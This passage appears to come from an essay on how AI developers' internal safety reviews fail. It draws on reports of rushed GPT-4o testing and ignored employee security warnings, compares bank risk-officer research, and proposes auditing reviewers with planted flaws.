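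The GPT-4 episodes are a reason to ask whether OpenAI's directors now receive the SAG's recommendations from the group itself or from the chief executive. They aren't direct evidence about the company's current review, because they predate both the *Preparedness Framework* and the SSC.

### Too little time, and warnings that went nowhere

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, is the best-known case of hurried testing. Fortune (2024), citing people familiar with the situation, reported that staff had only nine days to test the model's safety before launch. Outside testers had also worked on earlier versions. The hurry does not prove that the decision to launch was wrong, since the model was far less capable than those of 2026. But leaders who set a launch date first and leave nine days for safety tests make it hard for themselves to accept bad results. More dangerous models have not always had more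 testing time. Apollo Research had three days with Astra in 2026, although OpenAI had rated that model Critical for cyberattacks.

The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in are more recent and more directly relevant. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that employees had emailed their concerns about monitoring. Emails are better evidence than memories because they have dates and their writers could not have known what would happen. They would let an investigator establish who received the warning and what that person did next. OpenAI could resolve much of the dispute by showing the emails and replies to an independent reviewer.

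OpenAI appears in this record far more often than its competitors. Its conduct may be part of the reason, but its former executives have also testified under oath in a lawsuit, and the company has published detailed reports on its own failures. Other developers may have had similar problems that no one has had to disclose in court. The record is therefore useful for learning how reviews fail, but not for ranking companies.

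### What happened at banks

Banks provide better statistics, because there are many of them and the financial crisis of 2007–2008 tested them all at once. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how strong and independent the risk managers were at large American bank holding companies. The index covered whether a bank had a chief risk officer, how senior and well paid that officer was, and how active and experienced the board's risk committee was. They compared the index with each bank's tail risk, meaning how badly its shares did on their worst days.

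Banks with a higher index before the crisis had lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during it, and their shares performed better. The link with lower tail risk also held over a longer period that included calmer years. For that period the researchers compared each year's risk with the previous year's index, which makes it less likely that the lower risk led to the higher index. But a bank with cautious owners might both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, so the owners' caution, rather than the officer, could explain the lower risk.

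Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, found that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and a higher return on equity during the crisis than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More familiar signs of good governance, such as an independent board, mostly made no clear difference, and some were associated with worse results. An AI company may therefore gain less from adding respected outsiders to its board than from having its safety officer report directly to the board.

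The comparison is useful because risk officers at banks and at AI companies face a very similar conflict with the people who earn the money. AI companies have neglected to appoint executive risk officers, even though this is one of the few practices with measured support from another industry. The median score for this practice in the study by Stelling and colleagues was 0%.

The comparison with banks fails because different people bear the losses. When a bank fails, its shareholders lose money, so share prices are a reasonable measure of how well it managed risk. Most of the harm from a biological attack would fall on people with no connection to the AI company, whose shares might rise for years while it took the risk. A researcher who judged AI companies' risk management by their share returns could therefore rate the most reckless company highest.

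A bank's risk officer also has decades of data on bad loans, and borrowers don't usually study the bank's controls to defeat them. An AI safety officer has test results that may understate the model's capabilities, and faces opponents who adapt to filters. Bank supervisors can support a risk officer by ordering the bank to change its practices, while a safety officer in an AI company has much less outside help. The banking studies are still a good reason to give the safety officer direct access to the board, but they aren't a sound basis for predicting how much that would reduce catastrophic misuse.

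### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe so far | The average risk per release is not enormous | Whether the review made any difference |
| Well-known refusals | Leaders will sometimes accept a cost | How many other models they should have refused |
| Framework scores | Which rules a company has not written down | Whether leaders follow the rules or judge well |
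| Admissions and missing documents | A particular company broke a particular promise | How often others did so unnoticed |
| Testimony and leaked warnings | How a review can fail from the inside | How common the failure is |
| Studies of banks | Independent risk officers go with smaller losses | Whether they cause them, and how far this applies to AI |

A company could measure its review more directly by testing the reviewers. An auditor would take files from past releases and plant a serious flaw in some of them, such as a filter test run on the wrong version of the model. The advisory group and the signatories would decide on each file without knowing which ones the auditor had altered.

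If the reviewers caught 17 of 20 planted flaws, the estimated detection rate would be 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 97%. Their decisions on the unchanged files would show how often they object to a sound release. A board could repeat the exercise after changing the rules, for example by giving the safety officer a veto, to see whether the results improve. To keep the reviewers from recognising old cases, the auditor could borrow files from another developer or change the details.

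Reviewers may behave differently in an exercise, because no launch date or revenue depends on their answer. And an auditor can plant only the kinds of flaws that somebody has already thought of.
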